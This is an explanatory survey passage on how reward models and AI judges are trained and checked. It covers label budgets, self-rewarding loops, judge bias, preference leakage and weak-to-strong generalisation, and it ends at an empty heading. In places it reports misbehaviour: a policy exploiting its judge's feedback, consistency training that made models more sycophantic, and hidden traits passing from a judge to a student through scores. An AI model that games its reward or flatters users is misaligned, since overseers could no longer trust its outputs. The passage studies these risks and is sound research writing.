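*Skywork-Reward-V2* gets more from each human label by using it several times. Its reward model trains mainly on AI-labelled pairs, and the developers use the human-labelled pairs to find where it fails. For each human-labelled pair, they retrieve similar pairs from a large pool and have language models label them. They retrieve eight if the reward model got the human-labelled pair wrong. If it chose correctly with confidence p, they retrieve 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four at 60% confidence and one at 90%. The human-labelled pairs also serve as worked examples in those language models' prompts.

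In the large automatic stage, the human labels also train a separate "gold" reward model. One filter keeps a public preference pair only if its original label agrees with the gold model and with either the language-model judges or the main reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without new labelling. In an experimental version, the developers also reversed the labels of rejected pairs and added them back, which raised the average benchmark score from 85.8% to 88.6%.

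In an early version of the data, 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter *Skywork-Reward-V2* model to beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought no improvement over the initial model. If the annotators kept up their 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week for all nine months, they labelled roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs, less than half a percent of the 26 million in the final training set.

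### Asking where reward models disagree

Choosing the pairs with the least certain labels has a drawback, since people may be just as divided about them. *Active learning* methods try to choose the questions whose answers would teach the reward model most. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep a whole range of reward models that fit the labels so far, and choose the pair that maximises

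information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

H is the entropy in bits, which is 1 for a 50% prediction and 0 for a certain one. If every model gives answer A a 50% chance, both terms equal 1 and the gain is zero. Every model already predicts that people are evenly divided, and one more human label would not change that. If half the models give A a 95% chance and the other half give it 5%, the average prediction is again 50%, but each model's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. The gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits, because the human label will show which half is probably right.

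Training many large reward models takes a lot of compute. Zhou and Biyik use less by varying the model along only a few directions in its parameter space and updating a probability distribution over them after each label. On continuous-control tasks, their method needed no more labels than four alternatives and ran much faster. They did not test it on language models, whose reward models are far larger.

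### Exact labels or comparisons

Developers sometimes have a choice between kinds of human label as well. An expert might rate an answer's accuracy exactly, which is slow, or say which of two AI ratings is closer to the truth. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, study how to divide a budget between the two. A comparison costs 1 unit and an exact label costs c units, with c greater than 1. Since anyone who knows the exact value can work out which AI rating is closer, an exact label includes the comparison. The budget B must cover

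c · (number of exact labels) + (number of comparisons) ≤ B

Dong and colleagues show that some exact labels are always necessary. If two AI ratings are 6 and 7, a person asked which is closer to the true value will choose 6 whether that value is 5 or 2. Comparisons alone can therefore leave an error shared by both ratings undetected, however many the developer buys. Comparisons are worth adding if they provide enough information for their price, which the method estimates from an initial set of exact labels. It then sets each item's probability of receiving an exact label, a comparison or neither to minimise the variance of the final estimate.

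The researchers tested the method on the politeness of online requests, using AI ratings from GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and it clearly beat the baseline strategies. They derived the comparisons from existing human scores, so the test did not include the mistakes real annotators make when comparing. The method estimates a statistical quantity, here the relationship between hedging and politeness, and the researchers did not use it to train a reward model. It would best suit tasks where people can rate answers against a clear standard, because ordinary preference pairs have no exact reward to look up.

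### A worked budget

Suppose a developer has $13,000 to measure how often people prefer longer answers. Human labels cost $1.30 and AI labels cost 1 cent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the best share of pairs for people to label when the judge labels all of them. If the developer first rescales the judge's labels to predict the human ones as well as possible, their formula becomes

human share = √[(AI price / human price) × (1 − ρ²)/ρ²]

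In the hypothetical test on 400 pairs, where the judge and people agreed 76.5% of the time, ρ is 0.53 and ρ² is 0.28. The share of pairs to send to people is √(0.0077 × 0.72/0.28), or 14%. Each pair costs an average of 0.14 × $1.30 + $0.01, or about 19 cents, so $13,000 covers 67,700 pairs. People label 9,480 of them for $12,320, and the judge labels all of them for $680. The estimate is as precise as one from 12,500 human labels, but the same budget would buy only 10,000 human labels.

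| ρ | Human labels | AI labels | Spent on people | Worth in human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9,730 | 34,900 | $12,650 | 10,400 |
| 0.53 | 9,480 | 67,700 | $12,320 | 12,500 |
| 0.7 | 9,210 | 102,900 | $11,970 | 16,600 |
| 0.9 | 8,470 | 199,300 | $11,010 | 37,700 |

In every row, more than four-fifths of the money goes to human labels. The split changes so little that a rough measurement of ρ is enough for planning. Angelopoulos and colleagues measure ρ on the first 200 items, all labelled by humans, and also use those labels in the final estimate.

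The human share depends on the square root of the price ratio, so price has only a moderate effect. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that marking hate speech on TikTok cost 8.3 cents per human label and 0.1 cents per AI label. Using that price ratio of 83 instead of 130 would raise the human share from 14% to 18%. With experts who charge $10 a label, the human share would fall to 5%.

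A more expensive judge has to match human labels much more closely to justify its price. At $1.30 per human label and a ρ of 0.53, using the judge is better than spending the whole budget on human labels only if an AI label costs less than about 11 cents. At 36 cents per label, the estimate for GPT-5.2 Pro on sentiment labels, a judge would need a ρ above 0.82, or about 91% agreement on a balanced task.

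## When a model judges its own answers

The model in training is the easiest judge to obtain because the developer already has it. Lee and colleagues showed that this can work in a helpfulness test with direct scoring, but it is less clear how a model can learn from its own judgments.

### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had one model, Llama 2 70B, write answers, score them and train on the result. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of scoring. To make the scoring examples, an early version of the model rated answers that people had already ranked, and the researchers kept the ratings that put the answers in the human order. The loop then had five steps:

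1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts in the style of the human-written ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. It scores each answer out of 5 three times, and the researchers average the scores. The instructions award points for qualities such as relevance, coverage and clarity.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
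5. The model trains on these pairs with DPO, and the new model repeats the process.

The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. GPT-4 compared each model with its predecessor on 256 prompts. The first-round model won 55.5% of its comparisons and lost 11.7%, and the second-round model won 47.7% and lost 12.5%. Against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, the win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The researchers also judged answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote them, and saw the same trend.

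The answers became 2.3 times as long over the two rounds, which may explain part of the rise. Accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on school mathematics problems and from 35.5% to 31.9% on factual questions, tasks that the training prompts barely covered. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the loop mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

The model's agreement with human rankings also rose, from 78.7% before the first round to 80.4% after it and 81.7% after the second. A fixed reward model cannot improve as a judge during training. But the test set had only 541 examples, so a gain of one or two points could be chance. Training on the scoring examples before the first round had raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, so human rankings contributed far more than the loop did. The wording of the scoring instructions also mattered more than either round. With a multiple-choice version of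 the five-point scale, agreement before training on the scoring examples was 26.6% instead of 65.1%.

Later versions mostly try to improve the judging. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also judges its own judgements and trains on the better ones. The argument for this method is that if the judge stops improving, the policy can soon exploit its feedback. Meta-Rewarding also adds a correction for length. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of a mathematical solution. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) trains a model so that its internal reward signals agree.

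### Learning without new information

Training a model on its own judgments, without outside labels, cannot add information about which answers are good. Huang, Block and colleagues argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) that it can make information already in the model easier to use. For example, a model can easily compute the probability of a given answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but finding the most probable answer is much harder because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length.

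Choosing the most likely token at each step can miss the most likely answer. Suppose a model gives "Yes, always" a probability of 0.4, and "No, never" and "No, rarely" 0.3 each. The most likely first word is "No", at 0.6, but the most likely answer is "Yes, always".

Huang and colleagues use the term *sharpening* for any training that moves probability towards the answers with the highest *self-reward*, a score computed by the model itself. The score could be a written verdict, as in the self-rewarding loop, but their theorems use the log-probability of the answer under the starting model. They call a model sharpened if it gives the top-scoring answer a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts.

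Putting log π_ref(y|x) in place of the reward in the KL-penalised problem gives the solution

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)^(1 + 1/τ) / Z(x)

This raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to sum to one. As the penalty τ shrinks toward zero, the probability of the most likely answer approaches one.

For example, suppose a model has to find the positive solution of x² − 4x = 12, which is 6. It answers 4 50% of the time, 6 30% of the time and 8 20% of the time. The last column shows what happens if the model instead checks its answers, rejects 4, accepts 6 and mistakenly accepts 8.

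| Answer | Starting model | Sharpened, τ = 1 | Sharpened, τ = 0.25 | Filtered by its own verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (wrong) | 50% | 66% | 92% | 0% |
| 6 (right) | 30% | 24% | 7% | 60% |
| 8 (wrong) | 20% | 11% | 1% | 40% |

Sharpening lowers the model's accuracy from 30% to 7%. If 4 had been the right answer, the same training would have raised it from 50% to 92%. Sharpening by probability therefore improves accuracy only if a model's most likely answers tend to be right.

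On many reasoning tasks, a model can improve its answers by using its own probabilities to choose among them. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question from each of seven models on six tasks and kept the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. This often beat generating a single answer by choosing the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning on the selected answers also improved the models they tried it on.

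A model can improve by judging its own answers only if its samples include the top answer. If the starting model gives that answer a probability of one in a thousand, a developer needs about a thousand samples to see it once. Huang and colleagues prove that, on the hardest problems, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the average of 1/π_ref(top answer), where π_ref is the starting model's probability. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes succeed with fewer samples.

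### The generation–verification gap

In the example, the model's verdicts were more useful than its probabilities, since substituting 6 into the equation is easier than solving it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage. If J(f) is the average quality of model f's answers, and g is the model that judges them, then

gap(f, g) = J(f's answers, reweighted by g's verdicts) − J(f)

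When a model judges itself, f and g are the same. In the example, filtering raises accuracy from 30% to 60%, so the gap is 30 points. If the model had rejected only the answer 8, which makes up 20% of its outputs, accuracy would have been 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% and the gap 7.5 points. If it had rejected only the correct answer, 6, accuracy would have fallen to zero and the gap would have been −30 points. One round of training improves the model by at least the gap, minus any error in reproducing the filtered answers.

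Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama-2 7B solved some of the mathematics problems, but filtering their answers by their own judgments left accuracy unchanged or lowered it with nearly every way of judging. In larger models, with the more reliable judging methods, filtering removed a larger share of the errors as training compute increased.

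A task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of four-by-four sudoku puzzles before filtering its answers and 25.8% after. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.1% and gained nothing from filtering.

On factual questions, the gap was below 1 point for Qwen-2 models of every size tested. Song and colleagues suggest that a model needs the same fact to check an answer as to produce it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre qualify this in *The Future of Facts* (2026). They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answers before they could produce them, and the difference usually disappeared with more training. When they then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answers collapsed, while recognition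 declined more slowly.

So a model may benefit from judging its own answers about facts that it has seen only a few times. The results may differ because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves, whereas in self-training a model has to reject errors that were plausible enough for it to generate. Facts that change cause another problem. When the researchers replaced one invented fact with another, the models gave the new answer but accepted both as correct, so a model judging this way would not mark down an outdated answer.

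### Why the gains stop

When Song and colleagues repeated the filtering and training on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It fell at about the same rate for all models, which ranged from 7 to 72 billion parameters. For the two smaller models, part of the first round's gain came from learning the required answer format.

The answers also became less varied. The researchers measured this with *pass@k*, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Over the rounds, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, so the models were right more often on a single attempt but solved fewer questions when given many attempts. The equation shows how the fall at large k can happen. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, ten samples include it 97% of the time. If sharpening reduces that probability to 7%, ten samples include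 it only 52% of the time, and in the remaining cases no judge can select it.

One remedy is to keep only the answers that pass several kinds of check. For Qwen-2 1.5B, the best single check gave a gap of 5.3 points, and combining it with a written score raised the gap to 7.7. For Qwen-2 72B, combining all three checks raised it from 2.5 to 3.7 points. A larger gap gives each round more to learn from, but combining checks doesn't restore answers the model has stopped giving.

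### A guarantee for repeated rounds

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about a model that supplies its own reward over many rounds. The reward in round t is log π_t(y|x), the log-probability that the current model gives an answer. In each round, the developer samples n prompts with two answers each and computes the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. A new model learns to reproduce those differences in its DPO reward, then supplies the reward for the next round. The theorem does not cover the loop that Yuan and colleagues used, because the model in the theorem never writes a verdict.

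The quality of the starting model enters through the *policy condition number*:

κ₀ = average over prompts of 1/π₀(top answer | x)

κ₀ is 2 for the equation example and can be much larger for longer answers. If no token has a probability above 0.9, a 100-token answer has a probability of at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000, so κ₀ is at least roughly 38,000.

The first theorem limits what a single update can do. It counts a prompt as a failure if the new model gives its own top answer a probability of one half or less. Above one half, choosing the likeliest token at each step is certain to find that answer. Fu and colleagues prove that there are problems on which every method fails on a share of prompts of at least about

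√(κ₀ · log|Π| / n)

where |Π| is the number of models that training could produce. Unless n is much larger than κ₀ · log|Π|, the failures remain common. This is a worst case, so a particular model may do better from an equally poor start.

The second theorem covers T rounds. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

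1/(γδ√n) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives its top answer to any prompt. The margin γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and the runner-up. The term with κ₀ shrinks with each round, and the remaining error falls as 1/√n.

The margin matters because every answer other than the top one has a reward at least γ lower. If the average reward is within g of the maximum, the total probability of those other answers, averaged over prompts, is at most g/γ. Their total probability can therefore be δ or more on at most a fraction g/(γδ) of prompts. More samples reduce g.

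The proof needs these assumptions:

- The set Π contains the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem, and training finds the minimum of its loss.
- The KL penalty τ is at most about 1/√n. With 10,000 pairs and τ = 0.01, the exact solution raises every probability to the power of 101. In the equation example, the wrong answer 4 would take practically all the probability in one round.
- The minimum confidence c is above zero for every prompt and every round.
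- Every prompt has a single top answer in every round, so γ is above zero. Two phrasings with nearly equal probability make γ tiny and the bound very large.
- The developer samples new pairs from the current model in each round.
- The set Π is finite. A second version of the theorem replaces this with models whose log-probabilities depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. Extending the proof to the transformer networks behind real language models remains an open problem.

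Fu and colleagues' bound gives little support to their conclusion that repeated rounds overcome a poor start. Since c also covers the starting model, √κ₀ cannot exceed 1/√c. The term that shrinks with more rounds is therefore never larger than the term that stays, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. A poor start also makes c small. For the 100-token answer, 1/√c is at least 194. With γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, getting the bound below 10% would take about 1.5 billion pairs per round, even ignoring the omitted factors.

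The theorem defines success as the final model concentrating its probability on its own top answer, whatever that answer is, and does not involve human preferences. A model that always answered 4 would meet this definition perfectly. Fu and colleagues describe the early rounds as building internal consistency rather than fitting an external preference. To conclude that people would like the result, a developer has to assume that the model's most probable answers are also the ones people prefer.

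Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also treat self-judging as a form of consistency training, which they favour. They warn that a model can become consistent in useless ways, such as by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They recommend training on outside data or rewards at the same time, or limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic (more inclined to agree with the user).

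### Shared blind spots and self-preference

A model that has learned a false fact may both write it and approve it. A different judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how similar two models' mistakes are:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

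Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their errors were independent. On yes-or-no questions, two models with 90% accuracy would agree by chance on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure, called CAPA, also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

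In one study, nine language models judged written answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

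Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A better judge from another company may therefore make fewer errors than the one it replaces but share a larger fraction of them with the policy.

Judges also tend to favour text they wrote themselves. In a self-rewarding loop, a fixed bonus for the judge's own writing is harmless, since both answers in a pair come from the same model and the bonus cancels. But in Song and colleagues' experiments, each model most often scored its own answers 10 out of 10, which loses information by creating ties. Self-preference does more damage when the candidate answers come from several models, because the judge can then prefer its own answer for its style. It also does damage inside the loop if the judge rewards the answers most typical of its own style, since each round then makes that style more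 common.

### Judges related to the model they train

A judge can also favour a model that has learned from it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. Each teacher then judged pairs of students. The *preference leakage score* compares a teacher's win rate for its own student with the mean of the two teachers' win rates for that student. It is the percentage by which the first exceeds the second, averaged over both teachers. If each teacher gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other's student 40%, the mean for each student is 50% and the score is 20%.

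With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The results for the larger Qwen-2.5-14B were similar. The researchers then varied the relationship between judge and teacher for the GPT-4o and Gemini students:

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
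| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer had trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These students had imitated their teachers' answers. When the teachers only labelled preference pairs for DPO, the score was 5.2%, so training on labels produced far less bias than training on answers. The score rose with the share of a teacher's answers in the training data, and there was no clear threshold below which the bias disappeared. Bias was generally stronger on subjective questions than on mathematics.

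The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing, but a small classifier trained to identify which of the three students wrote an answer was correct 82.4% of the time. Style and formatting seem to account for much of the effect. In a repeat with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their distinctive style reduced the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting reduced it to 9.8%.

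Li and colleagues then tested remedies on human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's or a related model's output. They measured how much more often the judge wrongly favoured the related model than the other one. The difference was 17.8 points without a remedy, 18.3 with an instruction to avoid the bias and 15.6 with written reasoning. Paraphrasing the answers gave 18.7, so the benefit of rewriting did not carry over to this test. Only *contextual calibration*, which adjusts the judge's scores using a separate set of examples, reduced the difference substantially, to 7.3 points.

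### Traits passed on through scores

A judge might also pass on traits that have nothing to do with the answers it scores. Earlier experiments on *subliminal learning* showed that a student trained on number sequences written by a teacher can acquire the teacher's traits, even after the sequences are filtered. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) tests whether labels alone can do the same. A judge with a favourite animal labels number sequences, the student trains on those labels, and the researchers then ask the student to choose among five animals. Both models are copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, because earlier work had found stronger effects when teacher and student were the same model.

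*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to train a student on scores from a judge that was trained to prefer one animal. The student writes invented syllables or numbers and never receives any text from the judge. The student's preference still moved towards the judge's preferred animal, compared with a student whose judge preferred a different one.

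The feature test on 400 human-labelled pairs would miss such an effect, because nothing in a string of syllables refers to an animal. A preference for an animal is harmless, though, and the experiment doesn't show that scores on ordinary conversations would pass on a more serious trait.

The researchers detected no transfer when they used different data to build the same preference into the judge, or when they used a different model as the judge. Those judges gave high scores to other strings. A judge from another model family may therefore prevent this transfer, even if it shares many of the student's blind spots.

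## When the judge is weaker than the model it trains

A developer training its most capable model has no better model to use as a judge. It can have the model judge its own answers, or it can use an older or smaller model, which is cheaper. In experiments, a model trained on a weaker judge's labels often ends up more accurate than the judge, although a model that reproduced those labels perfectly would repeat all of the judge's mistakes. Researchers call this improvement over the judge *weak-to-strong generalisation*. The factor-two limit on the savings from a weak judge does not rule it out, because that limit applies to unbiased measurement, not to what a model can learn from flawed labels. As in distillation, the judge is called the *teacher* and the model in training is called the *student*.

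### The 2023 experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people. They worked at OpenAI with pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the training compute of the smallest. Each experiment had three steps:

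1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a large model on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the best accuracy it could have reached.

The result is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − teacher) / (large model with correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 65%, and the large model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered 5 of the 20 points between the teacher and the large model, or 25%.

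With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering science questions. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest teachers but sometimes more than 40% from teachers closer to their own size. When predicting human preferences on the data behind ChatGPT's reward models, students recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the teacher was not much smaller.

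The remedies that worked elsewhere did little for reward models. On the language tasks, an extra loss term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher, raised the share recovered to nearly 80%. Training a chain of models of increasing size, each teaching the next, helped on chess but not in reward modelling. For reward models, first training the student to write the answers in the preference data, good and bad alike, without any labels, raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points.

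Stopping training early also helped. When the teacher was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy on human preferences rose at first, then fell during the first pass through the data because it began learning the teacher's mistakes. Training on the answers first and then stopping at the peak raised the share recovered to 30–40%. Burns and colleagues count stopping at the peak as cheating because finding it requires correct labels, but a developer with a small human-labelled set can do it legitimately.

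Burns and colleagues list the poor result on reward models as an open question. They also warn that their language tasks may be too easy a test, because the large model had probably seen similar questions with human answers during pretraining.

### Why disagreement can be a good sign

Larger students in these experiments agreed less often with their teachers' mistakes, although training rewarded them for agreeing. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that under certain conditions a student improves on its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

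Their theorem is about models that output a number, such as a rating. Picture each model as a point, where the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between the two models' ratings. All the models that the student could become form a flat sheet. The true ratings are a point on the sheet, and the teacher is a point above it. Training moves the student to the point on the sheet nearest the teacher, which is directly below it. The line from teacher to student therefore meets the sheet at a right angle, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

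teacher's error = disagreement + student's error

If the teacher's average squared error is 0.30 and its average squared disagreement with the student is 0.10, the student's error is 0.20.

The sheet can have edges, provided that it is *convex*, meaning that the straight line between any two possible students contains only possible students. To see why, write t, s and r for the teacher's rating, the student's rating and the true one. Since t − r = (t − s) + (s − r), squaring and averaging gives

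average (t − r)² = average (t − s)² + average (s − r)² + 2 · average [(t − s)(s − r)]

If the last term were negative, moving the student slightly towards the truth would bring it closer to the teacher. Convexity allows that move, so training would already have made it. The last term is therefore zero or positive, and the student's error is at most 0.20.

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound that requires neither convexity nor a student that can represent the truth. With the same two numbers, this bound guarantees only that the student's error is below (√0.30 + √0.10)², or about 0.75. Without those conditions, disagreement could equally mean that the student has moved away from the truth.

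If the functions the student can represent form a flat sheet without edges, the student's disagreement with the teacher is exactly the part of the teacher's error that the student cannot represent. The student drops that part and copies the rest. Suppose a judge gives correct ratings plus a bonus for length, and the student is a reward model with length among its features. The student can reproduce the bonus exactly, so the disagreement is zero and the student is no better than the judge.

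Fine-tuning only a model's last layer satisfies the convexity condition, but fine-tuning all the layers generally does not. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to the cross-entropy loss that reward models use. For classification, it also replaces convexity with a mixture of k strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

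If the best possible student still has an error of ε, Charikar and colleagues' guarantee weakens by a multiple of √ε. When ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1, which could cancel the whole gain in the example. The guarantee is also weakened by a term for the limited number of labels. This term shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving the term takes 16 times as many labels.

The student must also have the better internal representation of the data, and size does not guarantee this. When Charikar and colleagues made the more capable network the teacher, the disagreement between student and teacher measured how much accuracy the student had lost. This also happened with a small teacher and a large student when both had very little pretraining data, because the smaller teacher had learned the better representation.

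The theorem suggests choosing among several teachers by training a student on each and keeping the student with the lowest value of teacher's error minus disagreement. In a test on predicting a property of molecules, this method picked the best of eight students. All eight had errors above the calculated limit (1.07 against 0.90 for the best student), so the rule was useful for ranking students but did not guarantee a maximum error.

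### When the neighbours have correct labels

For labels that are choices rather than ratings, as preference labels are, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain the student's improvement over its teacher by the teacher's labels on similar inputs. Suppose the teacher labels five paraphrases of one question, four correctly and one incorrectly. A student that treats paraphrases alike has to give all five the same label, and training favours the correct label because it matches four of the teacher's five.

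The theorem needs two conditions. The student must be *robust*, giving most inputs the same label as their neighbours, and the correctly labelled inputs must have enough neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones. Lang and colleagues measure this second property, *expansion*, with a number c. If c is 0.8, any sufficiently large group containing a share p of the correctly labelled inputs has neighbours that make up at least 0.8p of the wrongly labelled ones. For a fully robust student that fits the teacher's labels reasonably well, they prove

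student's error ≤ disagreement with teacher + α(1 − 1.5c)

where α is the teacher's error rate. With α = 0.20, c = 0.8 and 15% disagreement, the student is wrong at most 0.15 − 0.04 = 11% of the time. Disagreement raises this bound but lowers Charikar and colleagues', because their student is already the closest possible fit to the teacher. Here the student may also disagree because it has trained badly.

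Lang and colleagues tested the idea on film reviews with a crude teacher. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. A student that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly by relying on those two words, but it then copies every mistake. Their student was instead a simple classifier trained on a pretrained language model's numerical summaries of each review's meaning. On negative reviews, the teacher was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4% over five runs. On positive reviews, the teacher was wrong 33% of the time and the student up to 35%. The measured c was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, so the theory predicted where the correction would fail.

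A judge that favours long answers is a hard case for this theory too. Paraphrases of a long answer are usually also long, so the judge makes the same mistake on all the neighbouring answers, leaving no correct labels nearby to counteract the error in the student's training. Burns and colleagues' first experiments with different kinds of error are consistent with this explanation: students outperformed their teachers by more when the teachers' errors were harder to imitate.

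### Reward models on unfamiliar preferences

A student may beat its teacher on data like its training data by learning patterns specific to that dataset. To test for this, Le, Cao and colleagues trained weak-to-strong reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026). Three datasets were about helpfulness (Anthropic's helpfulness conversations, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic's harmlessness conversations, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). The teachers were Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the students had 8 billion. Each teacher trained on half of a dataset with its original labels, then relabelled the other half for the student.

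On the dataset they had trained on, students beat their teachers in 9 of 12 cases. The gains were between 1 and 5 points for Llama, but three of the six Qwen students did worse than their teachers. On other datasets about the same quality, the students' accuracy could fall a long way. These are the results for Llama with HelpSteer3 as the training data:

| Tested on | Teacher | Student | Large model, HelpSteer3's original labels | Large model, tested dataset's own labels |
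|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 53.0% | 54.4% | 61.0% | 72.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 63.9% | 68.7% | 73.5% | 77.3% |

On Anthropic's data the student is barely better than chance. Most of that loss would have occurred with any labels from HelpSteer3, since a large model trained on the original labels reaches only 61.0%. The datasets are very different, with preferred answers averaging 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's data. Averaged over all combinations, students were 6.4 points behind a model trained on the tested dataset's own labels. The change of dataset accounted for 5.2 of those points and the weak labels for 1.2. The students also beat their teachers on unfamiliar data in 22 of 24 cases. The study is therefore better evidence against relying on a single dataset than against using weak teachers.

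Le and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on weak labels damages general knowledge from pretraining. Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalises the student when its internal values for the answer's tokens move away from the copy's. They compared ANCHOR with simpler ways of limiting how much the student changes. The table shows gains over the teacher, in percentage points, for the same Llama student.

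| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic's helpfulness data | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Confidence loss | −2.1 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Early stopping | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Fewer trainable parameters | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Mixing the weights with the original model's | 1.4 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| ANCHOR | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

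Every method improved accuracy on unfamiliar data, so training less aggressively helps on its own. ANCHOR had the best balance for Llama trained on HelpSteer3, but the researchers had also chosen its strength on that combination. Over all the datasets and both model families, it cut the loss due to weak labels from 1.2 points to 0.2 and increased training time by about 14%. It failed for Qwen trained on HelpSteer3, where the student scored 2.6 points below its teacher on Anthropic's data.

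The study also shows that the share of the gap recovered is an unreliable measure when the gap is small. The teacher and the large model sometimes differed by only a few tenths of a point, and dividing by that difference gave values above 1,000%. For reward models, it is safer to compare plain differences in accuracy.

### Trusting the teacher when it is confident

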